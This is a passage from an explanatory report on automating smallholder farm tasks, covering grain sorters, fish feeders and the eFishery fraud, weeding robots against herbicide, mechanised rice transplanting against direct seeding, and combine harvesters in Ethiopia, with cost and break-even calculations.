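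These devices suit electric pumps. Most farmers in sub-Saharan Africa don't irrigate at all, and many African smallholders who pump water use small petrol or diesel engines that someone has to carry to the field, prime and start by hand. Solar pumps are a more likely route to automated irrigation there because they have electric motors. Companies that sell them on instalments often build in a mobile connection to switch off the pump if the buyer stops paying, and the same connection can let the farmer control it.

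An optical sorter removes stones and discoloured grains, a job people used to do entirely by eye. The grain slides down a chute in a thin layer past a camera. When the camera detects a stone or a discoloured grain, a valve fires a puff of air that knocks it out of the stream a few thousandths of a second later. Rice mills across Asia use these machines, and so do exporters of coffee, beans and groundnuts, who otherwise pay people to pick through the crop by hand.

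Cleaning grain is in the control-intensive half of Daum's table, yet engineers automated the sorting part of it decades before anyone sold a practical weeding robot. Sorting is easier to automate because the machine stays in one place indoors, and every grain passes the same spot under the machine's own lamps, against a plain background. Like a grain mill, a sorter can serve many farms without travelling to them. Sorters cost thousands of dollars at least, so mills and traders buy them, and smallholders use them only indirectly. They do little for a family that eats its own maize, because evenly coloured grain earns that family no extra money.

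### Fish feeders, and the company that invented its numbers

An automatic fish feeder is a hopper with a motor that scatters pellets over a pond at set times. More advanced models also adjust the amount of feed. Eruvaka, an Indian company owned by the feed producer Nutreco, sells shrimp feeders that use underwater sound to estimate how much the shrimp are eating.

The best-known maker of automatic fish feeders was Indonesia's eFishery, founded in 2013. In its first prototype, a text message opened a slide to release the feed. Later feeders cost $400 to $600, too much for many Indonesian fish farmers, International Finance reports. Labour savings alone would hardly justify that price. If hand feeding takes half an hour a day, the labour costs about $45 a year at Malawi's minimum wage, while a $500 feeder costs about $150 a year over five years at 15% interest. Farmers would have to recover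 the cost mainly by wasting less feed or growing more fish.

eFishery said that it had more than 400,000 feeders in use, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion in 2023. Investigators whom the board later hired first estimated that there were about 24,000. They then cut the figure to 6,300, of which only 600 were sending back data, according to TechNode Global, which summarized documents seen by Bloomberg. The real number was therefore under 2% of the claimed one. None of the company's water-quality sensors had reached a pond, its predictions of how much feed was needed were wrong almost half the time, and staff matched many farmers with buyers by hand. An Indonesian court sentenced the founder, Gibran Huzaifah, to nine years in prison in April 2026 over a fraud of roughly $300 million, the South China Morning Post's *Malaysia investigates state pension’s failed eFishery investment* (2026)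 reports.

The fraud shows that a company's own count can be unreliable, even after auditors and some of the world's largest investors have looked at it. It doesn't show that automatic feeders fail, and the aquaculture consultant Jonah van Beijnen, in *eFishery*, still thought the idea sound after the first findings came out. DJI's totals are more reliable because outsiders can check parts of them. American owners have to register their drones with the aviation authority, which had nearly 5,500 farm drones registered in July 2025, up from 1,000 eighteen months earlier. No such register covers fish feeders, pump switches or grain sorters in low-income economies, so nobody can say with much confidence how many are working there.

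## Can robots take over weeding?

Robots can already weed crops grown in tidy rows, but the robots whose prices are known cost far more than low-income farmers could pay. In parts of Africa, herbicide is replacing hand weeding first.

Weeding is still the farm task where AI has the most to offer. It takes a lot of time (61 person-days per hectare of maize in central Malawi) but little power, and the hard part is telling crops from weeds. Women do much of the weeding, though often not most of it. On Ethiopian teff fields where farmers use no herbicide, women supply 19 of the 45 days of weeding per hectare (Tamru, Minten and colleagues, 2016, *The rapid expansion of herbicide use in smallholder agriculture in Ethiopia*).

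### From camera to blade

A typical weeding robot photographs the ground beneath it, identifies the crop plants, and kills the others while keeping its wheels between the rows.

Most recent designs use a neural network, trained on labelled photographs, that draws a box around each plant and identifies it. Usama, Khan and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule for a laser robot they built in Islamabad, described in *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism*. Their software outlines each green patch, then treats the smallest patches as noise, the largest as crop and the rest as weeds. This works while the crop is larger than the weeds. The robot will miss a weed that has grown as big as the crop, and it may burn a crop seedling that came up late.

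Neural networks can use leaf shape and texture as well as size to tell crops from weeds, but overlapping leaves and look-alike plants still cause errors. Young barnyard grass looks so much like rice that people confuse them too. Glare from a flooded field also makes photographs harder to use.

Killing a crop plant is a worse mistake than missing a weed, because the robot can remove the weed on its next pass. The developers of a laser robot in Changchun, in north-east China, say its crop recognition rate is above 99.5%, according to China Daily's *Laser weed cutter set to slash need for herbicides* (2026). In a maize field with 40,000 plants per hectare, an error rate of 0.5% would kill at most 200 plants per hectare on each pass. At 5%, two passes could destroy nearly a tenth of the crop.

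The FarmDroid FD20, a solar-powered robot common in Europe, can weed a field without having to tell weeds from crops. It sows the crop itself, using satellite positioning to place each seed to within 8 mm, and later hoes everywhere else. A Malawian family that plants by hand would therefore have to hire it for sowing as well as for weeding.

Other robots steer by detecting rows of plants with a camera or laser scanner, which fails in crops grown from scattered seed, such as teff. Mud and bunds are also obstacles. The Islamabad robot climbed stones up to 10 cm high but could not get over a 15 cm mound of soil, and many bunds around rice fields are at least that high.

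Removing weeds between the rows is fairly easy, because a fixed hoe can scrape the whole strip. Weeds within the row are harder to reach. The FarmDroid's knives swing in and out between the crop plants, but people still have to remove some weeds by hand. A laser can reach closer to the crop, but it has to hit the weed's growing point. In grasses this point is often at or below the soil surface, so they can grow back. Targeted sprayers put a small dot of herbicide on each weed. The FarmDroid's optional sprayer treats patches 7 cm square.

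### What the machines have achieved

Two other designs from 2026 are for small farms. *TS-MAMP* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built in eastern China with the motors and batteries of scrapped low-speed electric vehicles. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (Merryman-Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tractor designed for a university course project in Florida to spray weeds in rice paddies.

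| Machine | Evidence so far | Recognition | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarmDroid FD20 | On sale in Europe | Not needed | About 1 km an hour | €89,000 plus extras |
| Changchun laser robot | Developers' field trials | Over 99.5% of crop plants | Up to 3.6 km an hour | Not announced |
| Islamabad laser robot | Prepared test field | 86.5% of weeds | 87 seconds per metre of row | Not given |
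| Robot from used vehicle parts | Field test of driving and plant detection | Score of 82% on 67 photographs | Not given | Under $450 without camera, computer or laser |
| Paddy tractor | Simulation and still photographs | Score of 0% for weeds | 1.2 km an hour, simulated | Not given |

The two laser robots differ greatly in speed. If maize rows are 75 cm apart, a hectare has about 13,300 metres of row. At 87 seconds per metre, the Islamabad robot would need 322 hours, or 40 eight-hour days, to weed it once. A Malawian farmer takes about 30 days if the 61 days cover two rounds of weeding. The farmer also clears the space between the rows, much of which this narrow robot would miss. Usama and colleagues timed the robot with a harmless laser pointer in place of the weeding laser, so actual weeding may take longer. In a separate accuracy test, the robot found 167 of 193 weeds and hit 97% of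 those it found.

The Changchun robot can kill 50,000 to 100,000 weeds an hour, according to its developers. A badly infested field with 100 weeds per square metre has a million per hectare, so clearing each hectare would take 10 to 20 hours. The developers plan to begin mass production by the end of 2026.

The leader of the Changchun team estimates that north-east China's 15.3 million hectares of maize would need 700,000 to 1.4 million of the robots, creating an industry worth 100 billion yuan. If that means total sales, each robot would cost roughly $10,500 to $21,000 and cover 11 to 22 hectares. The example $10,000 robot, working 20 hectares a year, broke even only at a wage of $10.60 a day, about five times Malawi's minimum wage.

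The robot made from used parts is much cheaper, but it has not yet been shown to work as a weeder. The $450 covers the frame, motors, batteries and drive electronics. An operator drives the robot by radio, and Shi and colleagues do not report how many weeds the laser attachment killed. Their detection software was trained to recognize pak choi and four kinds of weed using photographs taken around one Chinese city. It missed about a fifth of the plants in the test photographs, and 16% of its detections were wrong.

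Its old batteries together hold 0.6 to 0.8 kilowatt-hours. With a hoe instead of the laser, the robot would weed less than a fifth of a hectare per charge, or about one average field in Zonmon.

The paddy tractor exists only in software. Its simplified detection model scored zero for weeds because the boxes it drew were too small to count as matches. A larger model, which detects only rice and treats everything else as weeds, scored under 1% when tested on a second set of photographs with different labelling. Merryman-Smith and colleagues say their simulation omits several field conditions, including wheels slipping in mud, engine vibration and overhead sun on flooded fields. All their photographs came from Asia, so they don't know how well the software would recognize West African rice.

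Despite these failures, software can recognize weeds in at least some photographs of rice. The 2022 system that the students tried to copy scored 94% on its own paddy photographs. But a good score on photographs is weak evidence that a machine can cross the mud and kill the weeds without harming the rice.

*Agri-robotics in smallholder agriculture* (2026), a review that covers mainly Indian examples, also describes a paddy-weeding "duck robot" as suitable for small farms in the near future. Robots of this type move through the flooded field and stir up mud, which blocks the light that weed seedlings need. They don't have to recognize any plants, but they need a level field with a reliable depth of water, which most rain-fed rice fields lack.

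### Why the robot paid on one Bavarian farm but not another

*An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding* (Maritan, Spykman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed costing of a weeding robot. It models two 37-hectare farms in Bavaria, one conventional and one organic, each growing seven to nine hectares of sugar beet alongside other crops.

On the conventional farm, the FarmDroid weeded the beet eight times and sprayed small spots, replacing two ordinary herbicide sprays and using 90% less herbicide. On the organic farm, 13 robot passes replaced three passes with a tractor-drawn hoe and cut hand weeding from 144 to 22 hours per hectare.

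| Average yearly result, euros | Conventional, herbicide | Conventional, robot | Organic, tractor and hand weeding | Organic, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return before fixed costs | 57,728 | 58,612 | 59,176 | 73,098 |
| Return after fixed costs | 8,663 | −2,750 | 7,577 | 10,373 |

The robot added €11,000 to €12,000 a year to each farm's fixed costs. On the conventional farm, it replaced a method that was already cheap, so the return before fixed costs rose by less than €900. On the organic farm, it replaced workers who cost €15.74 an hour, which cut the yearly bill for hand weeding from about €16,800 to €2,900 in the model. That saving accounts for roughly all of the organic farm's gain in return before fixed costs.

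Organic beet sold for €90 a tonne, compared with €48 for conventional beet. The higher price more than made up for lower yields and helped the organic farm afford expensive weeding, but the farm received the same price with or without the robot.

These returns don't include the cost of the family's own work. With the robot, that work rose from about 0.8 days per hectare of organic beet to between 3.3 and 3.6, because family members had to supervise the robot, deal with stoppages and move it between fields. When Maritan and colleagues valued that time at a German farm wage, organic beet cost 3–5% more to produce with the robot than without it.

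This drawback would matter less on most smallholdings, where the family also does the hand weeding. The robot cut total labour on the organic beet, hired and family, from about 19 days a hectare to about six. It also protected the farm against a shortage of workers. When the organic farm was modelled with two seasonal workers instead of four, it lost up to 70% of its return before fixed costs without the robot and nothing with it.

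People weed by hand on a Malawian maize farm, as they do on the organic farm, but an hour's work in Bavaria costs as much as eight or nine days' work at Malawi's minimum wage. The FarmDroid costs over $100,000 with its battery pack and trailer, or about $20,000 a year over ten years at 15% interest. Hand weeding a hectare of maize in Malawi costs $122 at the minimum wage, so the robot would have to replace all the hand weeding on more than 160 hectares a year to pay for itself, even if it never needed repairs.

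The robot probably couldn't cover 160 hectares in time. If it weeds six rows half a metre apart, a single pass takes about 500 hours, or four weeks of 18-hour days, not counting time to move between plots.

### Herbicide got there first

Herbicide already does much of what a weeding robot would do for a farm family, and it is sold in many villages. Haggblade, Smale and colleagues surveyed 700 farm households in Mali's southern savannah in 2014–15 for *Causes and Consequences of Increasing Herbicide Use in Mali* (2016). Farmers had used herbicide on 61% of their maize and sorghum plots. They spent an average of $23 a hectare on it and said that hiring people to weed instead would have cost $52.

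Herbicide spread in Mali because it became cheap. The government did not subsidize it, though it paid half the price of fertilizer. The patent on Roundup, the best-known brand of the weedkiller glyphosate, expired in 2000, and traders turned to low-cost manufacturers in China and India. By 2014, Mali was importing more than twice as much herbicide as in 2000, at half the price in local currency. During the planting season, even bicycle and shoe repair shops sell it. A weeding robot would need a far more specialized network of dealers and mechanics.

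Farmers were more likely to use herbicide where wages were higher and herbicide was cheaper, much as the break-even formula predicts. Within 100 km of Bamako, the capital, weeding labour cost over $3 a day, herbicide cost about $7 a litre, and more than 75% of farmers used herbicide. At 400 km, labour cost about $2 a day, herbicide cost nearly $14 a litre, and 25% of farmers used it. Robot adoption would probably follow the same pattern, because parts and repairs would also cost more farther from the capital.

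Women used herbicide on 79% of the sorghum plots they managed themselves, compared with 47% of the family sorghum plots that male household heads managed. Haggblade and colleagues suggest that women may find it harder to call on relatives to weed for them. Women also keep the proceeds from their own plots, so the difference in herbicide use supports the idea that families invest more in saving women's time when women control the money.

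Ethiopian farmers treated 17% of their cereal land with pesticides, mostly herbicides, in 2004–05 and 30% ten years later. For teff, the share rose from 25% to 46%. In a 2011 survey of the country's more productive areas, 53% of households in the largest fifth by farm size used herbicide, but only 19% in the smallest fifth did.

The most common herbicide in Ethiopia, 2,4-D, cost 90 birr (about $4) a hectare in 2016. It kills broad-leaved weeds but not grasses, so farmers still have to weed by hand. Pallas, which also kills grasses, cost 1,100 birr (about $50).

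Teff farmers who used herbicide spent 25 days a hectare on weeding, compared with 45 for those who did not. Women did eight of those 25 days, and 19 of the 45. But farmers who buy herbicide may differ from those who don't, so herbicide may not explain the whole 20-day gap. When Tamru and colleagues compared plots belonging to the same farmer, the harvest per day of weeding was only about 18% higher with herbicide, which implies a saving of about seven days from the original 45. Even so, the herbicide 2,4-D would pay for itself at any wage above about 60 cents a day, not counting the cost of spraying.

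In India and China, too, farmers have turned to herbicides as labour has become scarce. Adoption is much more uneven in Africa. By one set of estimates, 55% of households in Ghana use herbicide, but only 1% do in Malawi and Niger. Where so few families use it, a robot would still compete mainly with hand labour. Mali's experience suggests that cheap herbicide could spread in these places long before robots become affordable.

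### What could still favour robots

Weeds are becoming harder to kill with chemicals. Usama and colleagues report that 269 species were known to resist herbicides by 2022. A blade or laser would still kill such weeds, but farmers usually try another herbicide first. In north-west India, a grass that infests wheat became resistant to the standard herbicide in the early 1990s, and farmers switched to newer products. Robots would become more attractive if weeds resisted every affordable herbicide.

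In the Office du Niger, a large irrigated rice scheme in Mali, more farmers are turning to glyphosate because flooding and hand weeding no longer control wild grasses that spread by underground stems. A robot with a blade would have the same problem as a person with a hoe, because the grass grows back from any stems left in the soil.

A herbicide ban would remove the cheapest alternative to the robot, but the robot would still be no cheaper than hand labour. Where wages are $2 a day, most families would probably go back to weeding with hoes. Bans also may not last. Sri Lanka banned glyphosate in 2015 over fears that it caused kidney disease, then allowed it again for tea and rubber in 2018.

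Poor-quality products weaken the case for herbicide too. In June 2016, Haggblade's team found 25 brands of glyphosate on sale in Mali, about half of them without regulatory approval. Smale and Haggblade found in *Counterfeit Herbicides Productivity and Family Labor Use on Farms in Mali* that registered herbicides reduced men's weeding work nearly twice as much as unregistered ones. Better inspection would cost less than using robots, and it would also make herbicide more competitive with them.

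Farmers in Ethiopia often spray without protective clothing, and some traders sell adulterated herbicide. A robot that weeds with a hoe or laser would avoid all the health risks of spraying. Hiring a drone to spray would also protect the farmer.

Robots have better prospects on organic farms, as they did in Bavaria. Smallholders who grow certified organic cotton, coffee or vegetables for export may earn a premium that covers some of the cost of a machine. Cotton and vegetables also often grow in rows. But families who grow ordinary maize to eat or sell at the local market get no such premium.

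Robots that spray only the weeds are also attracting investment. The Japanese machinery maker Kubota is backing Kilter Systems, a Norwegian start-up with such a robot (Hill, 2026, *Kubota backs high-precision robotic herbicide applicator*). Kubota already sells tractors and rice machinery across Asia, so it could help the robot reach small farms there. But compared with ordinary spraying, the robot saves mainly herbicide. Using 90% less would save about $21 a hectare at Malian prices, and less than $4 a hectare for an Ethiopian farmer who uses 2,4-D.

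A hire service in Mali could match the cost of herbicide by charging about $23 a hectare for a robot, if the robot weeds equally well and supervising it takes about as long as spraying by hand. If the robot covers 100 hectares a year and uses $2 of energy on each, that leaves $2,100 a year to buy and maintain it. At 15% interest over five years, with yearly maintenance at a tenth of the purchase price, the service could pay at most about $5,300 for the robot. If the robot covers only 20 hectares a year, the limit is about $1,050.

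## Will rice transplanting be automated, or abandoned?

Most rice farmers in low-income economies who stop transplanting by hand will probably switch to direct seeding, which means sowing straight into the field, rather than to robotic transplanters. Japan and Korea mechanized transplanting decades ago, and China is catching up. But transplanting machines need specially grown seedlings, and making the machines self-driving saves very little where wages are low. Some African rice farmers, including those in Pelebina, already use direct seeding, so they have no transplanting to automate.

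### Why farmers transplant rice

Transplanting gives rice a head start over weeds. The seedlings are several weeks old when they go into the field, so the farmer can flood the field early, which stops most weeds from sprouting. Rice sown directly in the field comes up alongside the weeds, and the farmer can't flood it as early because deep water would drown the young plants.

A nursery also saves water, land and seed. A traditional seedbed occupies 500 to 800 square metres per hectare of rice, according to *Raising of Rice Seedling and Mechanical Transplanting*, a 2026 review from Bangladesh by Paul, Nath and colleagues. For three or four weeks the farmer waters less than a tenth of the land, and the previous crop can finish ripening on the rest. The seedbed takes 40–50 kg of seed, while farmers who scatter seed over a whole field often use much more.

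The drawback of transplanting by hand is the labour. Paul and colleagues say that raising, pulling up and transplanting seedlings by hand takes over 300 hours a hectare, or about 38 eight-hour days, though other figures in their review imply only 15 to 20 days. The higher figure seems a better guide to Africa because it falls within the 30 to 60 days that Paresys and colleagues give for transplanting.

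### How a transplanter works

A mechanical transplanter plants from a mat of seedlings that resembles a strip of turf. Growers make the mat by spreading sprouted seed over about two centimetres of soil, in shallow plastic trays or on a perforated polythene sheet. The roots knit together, and after 15 to 30 days, depending on the season, the mat is strong enough to lift in one piece.

The operator slides the seedling mats onto a sloping rack on the machine. A metal claw pushes a small block from the bottom edge of the mat into the mud, and the rack shifts sideways so that the next stroke takes a fresh block. The claw cannot detect seedlings, so a bare patch in the mat leaves a gap in the field.

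The field has to be as even as the seedling mat. Floats under the transplanter slide over the mud and set the planting depth, and seedlings in a hollow may end up under water. Ahmed, Miajy and Bhandari, who describe the International Rice Research Institute's (IRRI) work in Bangladesh, report that waves from the moving transplanter pushed seedlings out of place in waterlogged fields.

Most of the remaining work is in the nursery. Raising seedling mats by hand takes 71–77 hours a hectare, according to Paul and colleagues, while one person with a machine can plant one or two hectares in a day. Together, the two tasks take about ten days a hectare, nine of them spent on the mats.

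### Why Korea has transplanters and Bangladesh doesn't

Machines did all of Korea's rice transplanting in 2023, according to official statistics in Tridge's *Mechanization rate of field crop ‘sowing and transplanting’ is only 18.2%*. They also did nearly all of Japan's. China started later. *Early trends, current status and future prospects of farm mechanization in Asia* (Khan and Rehman, 2019) reports that in 2013 Chinese farmers planted only 31.7% of their rice by machine, although machines already did 95.1% of the tillage and 80.9% of the harvesting.

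China's overall mechanization rate for rice had passed 88% by 2025, according to *Over Three-Quarters of Crops in China Are Planted, Harvested Using Machines* (Zhang, 2025). The official index weights tillage at 40% and planting and harvesting at 30% each. So even if machines did all the tillage and harvesting, they must also have planted at least 60% of the rice, by transplanting or direct seeding.

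In India, most farmers who transplant rice still do it by hand. Bakhtiar and colleagues found that only 0.9% of Bangladeshi farmers growing boro rice, the irrigated dry-season crop, used any planting machine in 2023.

Rising wages made Japanese and Korean farmers willing to pay for transplanters, but wages don't explain why Bangladeshi farmers took up combine harvesters so much faster than transplanters. Machine harvesting of boro rice rose from about 1% of farmers in 2018 to 20% in 2023, in the same villages and with the same rates of purchase subsidy. From 2020 to mid-2023 the government subsidized 8,912 combines and 371 transplanters. Officials gave priority to harvesting, which accounts for some of the difference, but the nursery is probably the larger obstacle, because a transplanter needs mats of seedlings that someone began growing weeks earlier. A combine needs no such preparation.

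Ahmed and colleagues found that Bangladeshi farmers didn't know how to grow the seedling mats, local markets didn't sell the trays, and villages had no skilled operators. Cold weather makes mats harder to raise for the boro season. Between 2023 and 2025, IRRI helped more than 1,000 farmers set up about 50 community nurseries, so that each family didn't have to learn the technique alone. Transplanters still depend on official promotion. BSS's *Planting paddy with rice transplanters inaugurated in Lalmonirhat* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government was launching a scheme to demonstrate them in one northern district.

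Zhejiang province in China has gone much further with nurseries. One centre there can supply seedlings for 2,000 hectares a year, and three-quarters of the province's counties subsidize machine transplanting. The share of rice transplanted by machine rose by 17.2 percentage points in 2025, to 64.3%, according to Huanqiu's *秧好一半禾 春耕“智”先行*. Wages can't have changed enough in one year to explain this, so the subsidies and nurseries probably caused most of the increase. A centre that supplies 2,000 hectares would need about 14,000 customers with fields the size of Zonmon's, all close enough for a truck to deliver the mats before they dry out.

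### Would a transplanter pay at African wages?

Bangladesh's subsidy records imply that a transplanter costs roughly $5,000 to $7,000 before the subsidy. A $6,000 machine paid off over five years at 15% interest, with yearly maintenance at a tenth of the price, costs about $2,390 a year. If it plants a hectare a day for 50 days a year and uses $5 of fuel per hectare, the machine costs $53 a hectare.

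A transplanting machine would replace 28 of the 38 days of hand work, so the break-even wage is about $1.90 a day, just under Malawi's minimum wage. But if hand transplanting takes only 17 days, as Paul and colleagues' lower figures suggest, the machine saves just seven days and the break-even wage rises to about $7.50. A hire service would need to measure how long local families spend transplanting before buying a machine.

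### What self-driving adds

A large transplanter usually needs two people, one to drive and one to load the seedling mats. Satellite steering keeps the machine on a straight line, which frees the driver to load the mats. Since 2020, Kubota has also sold a model in Japan that turns by itself at the end of each row while someone supervises.

Japanese farmers spent an average of 25 hours a hectare on nursery work and another 25 on transplanting for the 2024 crop, according to Japan's agriculture ministry, MAFF. A self-driving transplanter that replaced one of the two people in the field would save at most 13 of those 50 hours. In Bangladesh, one person with a small machine can plant a hectare in a day or less, so self-driving would save at most a day of labour per hectare. At Malawi's minimum wage, that day would be worth $2.

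Changing how seedlings are grown and planted can save as much labor as self-driving transplanters. The Asia Business Daily describes a 2022 demonstration in which Korean officials showed farmers a self-steering transplanter together with sparse planting. In sparse planting, growers sow the trays about twice as densely, and the machine plants roughly 50 clumps in a space that used to get 80. Together, these changes could cut the number of trays by about two-thirds. If nursery work fell in proportion, a Japanese farmer would save about 17 hours a hectare, more than self-driving could save.

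Someone also has to carry the seedling trays to the field, and one large state farm in north-east China now uses drones for this. Each drone can carry 65 kg over 200 metres in two minutes and moves 2,000 trays a day, more than five times what a person can carry, according to Huanqiu's *科技赋能解锁插秧“新姿势”*. People there still fill and water the trays, load the machines and replant the gaps.

### Sowing instead

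Direct seeding eliminates both the nursery and transplanting. The cheapest tool is a drum seeder, a row of plastic drums with small holes, mounted between two wheels. A person drags it across drained mud, and sprouted seeds fall out in lines. A tractor drill puts dry seed into unflooded soil. Drones usually scatter the seed, although some Korean ones fly 50 cm above the water and drop it in rows.

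In Saga, Japan, growers who sowed by drone cut the time for sowing, nursery work and planting from 38 hours a hectare to nine, according to MAFF. The Asia Business Daily's *Chungnam Utilizes 'Autonomous Driving and Drones' in Rice Farming* reports that, according to Korean officials, drone sowing takes about 80% less time than machine transplanting and costs up to 1.2 million won (about $1,000) less per hectare. The officials were promoting the method, but the Saga result makes the time saving credible.

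The economist Steven Brownstone told Rajagopalan that a drum seeder costs 5,000–6,000 rupees ($60–70) in the Indian state of Telangana and rents for 250 rupees a day (*Steven Brownstone on Agricultural Subsidies, Mechanization, and Historical Land and Labor Institutions*).

The best evidence on yields is a meta-analysis of trials at 188 sites in China, in which direct seeding yielded an average of 6.3% less than transplanting (Liao, Weng and colleagues, 2024, *Application Status and Development Suggestion of Direct-Seeding Rice Cultivation in China*).

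The table below values labour at $2 a day and assumes that two people with a drum seeder sow a hectare a day. It excludes seed, trays and later weeding. The yield figure is for direct seeding in general because Liao and colleagues' average doesn't separate results by tool.

| Method | Person-days a hectare, with nursery | Planting cost a hectare | Yield | Weeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand transplanting | 38 | $76 | Baseline | Early flooding holds them back |
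| Machine transplanting | 10 in Bangladesh, 6 in Japan | $73 | Similar, if the mats are even | As with hand transplanting |
| Drum seeder | 2 | $7 | 6.3% lower | More, but a push weeder fits between the rows |
| Tractor drill | Under 1 | Fee for one tractor pass | 6.3% lower | Most, because the soil starts dry |
| Drone | About 1 in Saga | No African price known | 6.3% lower | More, and hard to hoe if the seed is scattered |

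Some claimed yield gains from machine transplanting are much higher. The Bangladesh Rice Research Institute says its own transplanter, which also applies fertilizer, raises yields by 10–15%, according to BSS's *Using rice transplanter can increase harvest by 10-15pc* (2025). The fertilizer placement may account for part of any gain.

The drum seeder's lower yields can cancel out its savings. On a field that yields 4.8 tonnes a hectare, as in Zonmon, a 6.3% loss is about 300 kg of rice per hectare. At 25 cents a kilogram, that is worth $75, slightly more than the $69 the seeder saves. Liao and colleagues also found that farmers' net returns in China were about the same with either method.

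The yield loss from direct seeding varied widely by region. In the trials, yields fell by 18% in cold Jilin and 12% in Jiangsu, but did not fall significantly in Guangdong, Hubei or Hunan, further south. This is probably because starting rice in a nursery lengthens a short growing season, which matters less where it is warm for most of the year. Much of lowland Africa has a long warm season, as Guangdong does, so the loss there might be small. But weeds are the biggest risk of direct seeding, and researchers probably control them better than most families can, so losses on family farms could be larger than in the trials.

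### Why farmers take up direct seeding and then drop it

Farmers in Punjab and Haryana, in north-west India, have both automated and abandoned rice transplanting since 2020. Migrant workers from poorer states normally arrive each June to transplant the rice. In 2020 the Covid lockdown sent many of them home, and transplanting wages jumped. Punjab's farmers had tractors and could get seed drills, and by official estimates they sowed seed directly on about 500,000 hectares, roughly a sixth of the state's rice area, instead of transplanting seedlings.

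Two years later the workers had returned. Punjab offered farmers 1,500 rupees an acre for direct seeding, but officials verified under 100,000 hectares. The actual drop in directly seeded area was probably smaller than the drop in the figures, because the earlier figure was an estimate and the later one counted only farmers who applied for the money and passed an inspection. Haryana has paid considerably more per acre, but most of its rice farmers still transplant.

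Cheaper labour was only part of the reason. Farmers who tried direct seeding had trouble with weeds, and heavy rain soon after sowing can form a crust on the soil that seedlings can't break through. Direct seeding can save irrigation water, but farmers in Punjab get free electricity for their pumps, so using less water saves them no money.

Korean farmers were slow to adopt direct seeding for similar reasons. The Asia Business Daily's *Muan-gun Expands Distribution of New Technology for Direct Rice Seeding Using Drones* lists weedy rice, more complicated management and a reputation for lower yield and quality. Weedy rice is a wild-growing form of the crop, so herbicides that spare rice usually spare it too. Workers can recognize many of these plants in a transplanted field because they come up outside the rows.

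In Vietnam's Mekong Delta, most farmers have for years sown rice directly instead of transplanting it. They can drain and refill their fields when they need to, and they use herbicide. Direct seeding may suit families in Mali, who can buy herbicide cheaply, better than families in Malawi, where hardly anyone uses it.

Farmers also have to learn the method, since they must irrigate and weed differently. Brownstone points out that a village needs at most 20 drum seeders, so a manufacturer can't earn enough there to pay for training. Farmers have little interest in learning to use a tool they can't get, and nobody wants to rent one out if farmers don't understand it. In a Telangana trial that supplied both seeders and training, use of the seeders tripled.

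### Labour can go without a robot arriving

If all of Bangladesh's farmers switched to drum seeders, hand transplanting would disappear there without robots. A forecast that robots would take over transplanting would then be wrong about the technology but right that the manual work would end. Ploughing could also disappear if farmers sowed into unploughed soil, and herbicide is already replacing hand weeding in Mali.

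Direct seeding also shrinks the market for a better transplanter, and progress on weeding robots would shrink it further. Weed control is the main reason to keep transplanting, so a cheap robot that could weed direct-seeded rice might do more to end transplanting than a robot that plants seedlings.

Transplanting is likely to last longest in irrigated schemes like Zonmon's, where farmers can flood their fields early and get high yields. Farmers there are more likely to adopt ordinary transplanting machines with a shared nursery than self-driving ones.

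### Vegetables have no such way out

Farmers who grow cabbages, tomatoes or peppers have more reason to keep transplanting. The seeds are small, good hybrid seed is expensive, and weeds easily smother the slow-growing young plants. Growers can sow some of these crops directly, but few smallholders do.

Machines haven't taken over vegetable planting, even in Korea. In 2023, they transplanted all the country's rice but did 0% of the sowing and planting of cabbages, 0.3% for peppers and 2.6% for sweet potatoes, according to Tridge. Rice growers can justify a special nursery and machine because they plant one crop over large areas. Vegetable growers plant many crops on small areas, at different spacings and often through holes in plastic sheeting. A robot that could handle any seedling would therefore be more useful for vegetables than for rice, but each village would have far less vegetable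 land than rice land for it to plant.

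## Which harvests can machines take over, and which stay manual?

Machines can most easily harvest crops that ripen all at once and withstand rough handling. Combine harvesters cut wheat and rice without AI and are already spreading in Ethiopia. Cotton, sugarcane and groundnuts can follow where farmers grow uniform plants in large fields. Most fruit and vegetables in low-income economies will probably be harvested by hand for much longer, because some of the newest picking robots work at about the speed of one person, and a worker there costs around $2 a day.

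### Grain

On a combine harvester, a reel bends the stalks onto a moving blade, a spinning drum beats out the grain, and sieves and a fan separate it from the straw. The farmer wants every stalk cut, so the machine doesn't have to distinguish between them. The driver only has to steer and adjust the settings. Engineers could therefore build combines long before computers could recognize plants.

Harvesting machines spread quickly in Asia once good ones were available. In China, machines harvested about 15% of the rice in 2000 and 81% in 2013. In Bangladesh, with large subsidies, the share of boro rice farmers using them rose from 1% to 20% in five years. Diao and colleagues include crop varieties suited to mechanical reaping among the improvements that made mechanization feasible in Asia.

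Ethiopia is the best test for poorer countries because it was a low-income economy when its combine fleet began to grow. In *The rapid – but from a low base – uptake of agricultural mechanization in Ethiopia*, Berhane, Dereje and colleagues (2017) estimate that combines cut a quarter of the country's wheat area in 2014–15. They assume that 500 working machines each cut eight hectares a day for 120 days, or 960 hectares a year, which is seven times what the travelling crews from Peixian manage. Ethiopia's combines are larger and cost about $100,000 each, but if they worked only 60 full days, the share would be about 14%. In the researchers' household survey, farmers used machines to harvest only 6.5% of wheat plots, though the survey left out commercial farms and under-represented the main wheat area.

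Ethiopia's combine fleet has grown since 2016, when Berhane and colleagues counted about 700 working machines. A government plan described in 2merkato's *Ethiopia Sees Growth in Agricultural Mechanization* aims to expand the fleet from 2,700 to 15,000. An adviser to the agriculture ministry said in Capital Newspaper's *Engineers urge shift to local agricultural machinery manufacturing* (2026) that combine use had risen significantly in the past five years, helped by duty-free imports. In the wheat-growing Arsi Zone, 59% of 413 sampled farmers use combines, according to *Determinants of adoption and intensity of mechanization in Ethiopia*.

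Combines cost less than manual harvesting there, even at low wages. In one village in 2016, harvesting and threshing a quarter of a hectare by hand took nine person-days and ten hired oxen, and cost 1,270 birr (about $58), including the workers' food. Hiring a combine cost 750 birr. The two methods would have cost the same if labour, including food, had been 50 birr ($2.30) a day, less than half of what farmers paid. But these figures assume a yield of six tonnes a hectare, about three times the average for wheat farmers in the area. Combine owners charge by weight and raise the rate where yields are low.

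Ethiopian wheat farmers have also departed from the usual order of mechanization, in which land preparation comes before harvesting. In the household survey, they used machines to harvest 6.5% of wheat plots but to prepare the land on only 1.1%. This is probably largely because farmers who own oxen can plough without hiring anyone, whereas harvesting by hand takes many workers in the same few weeks.

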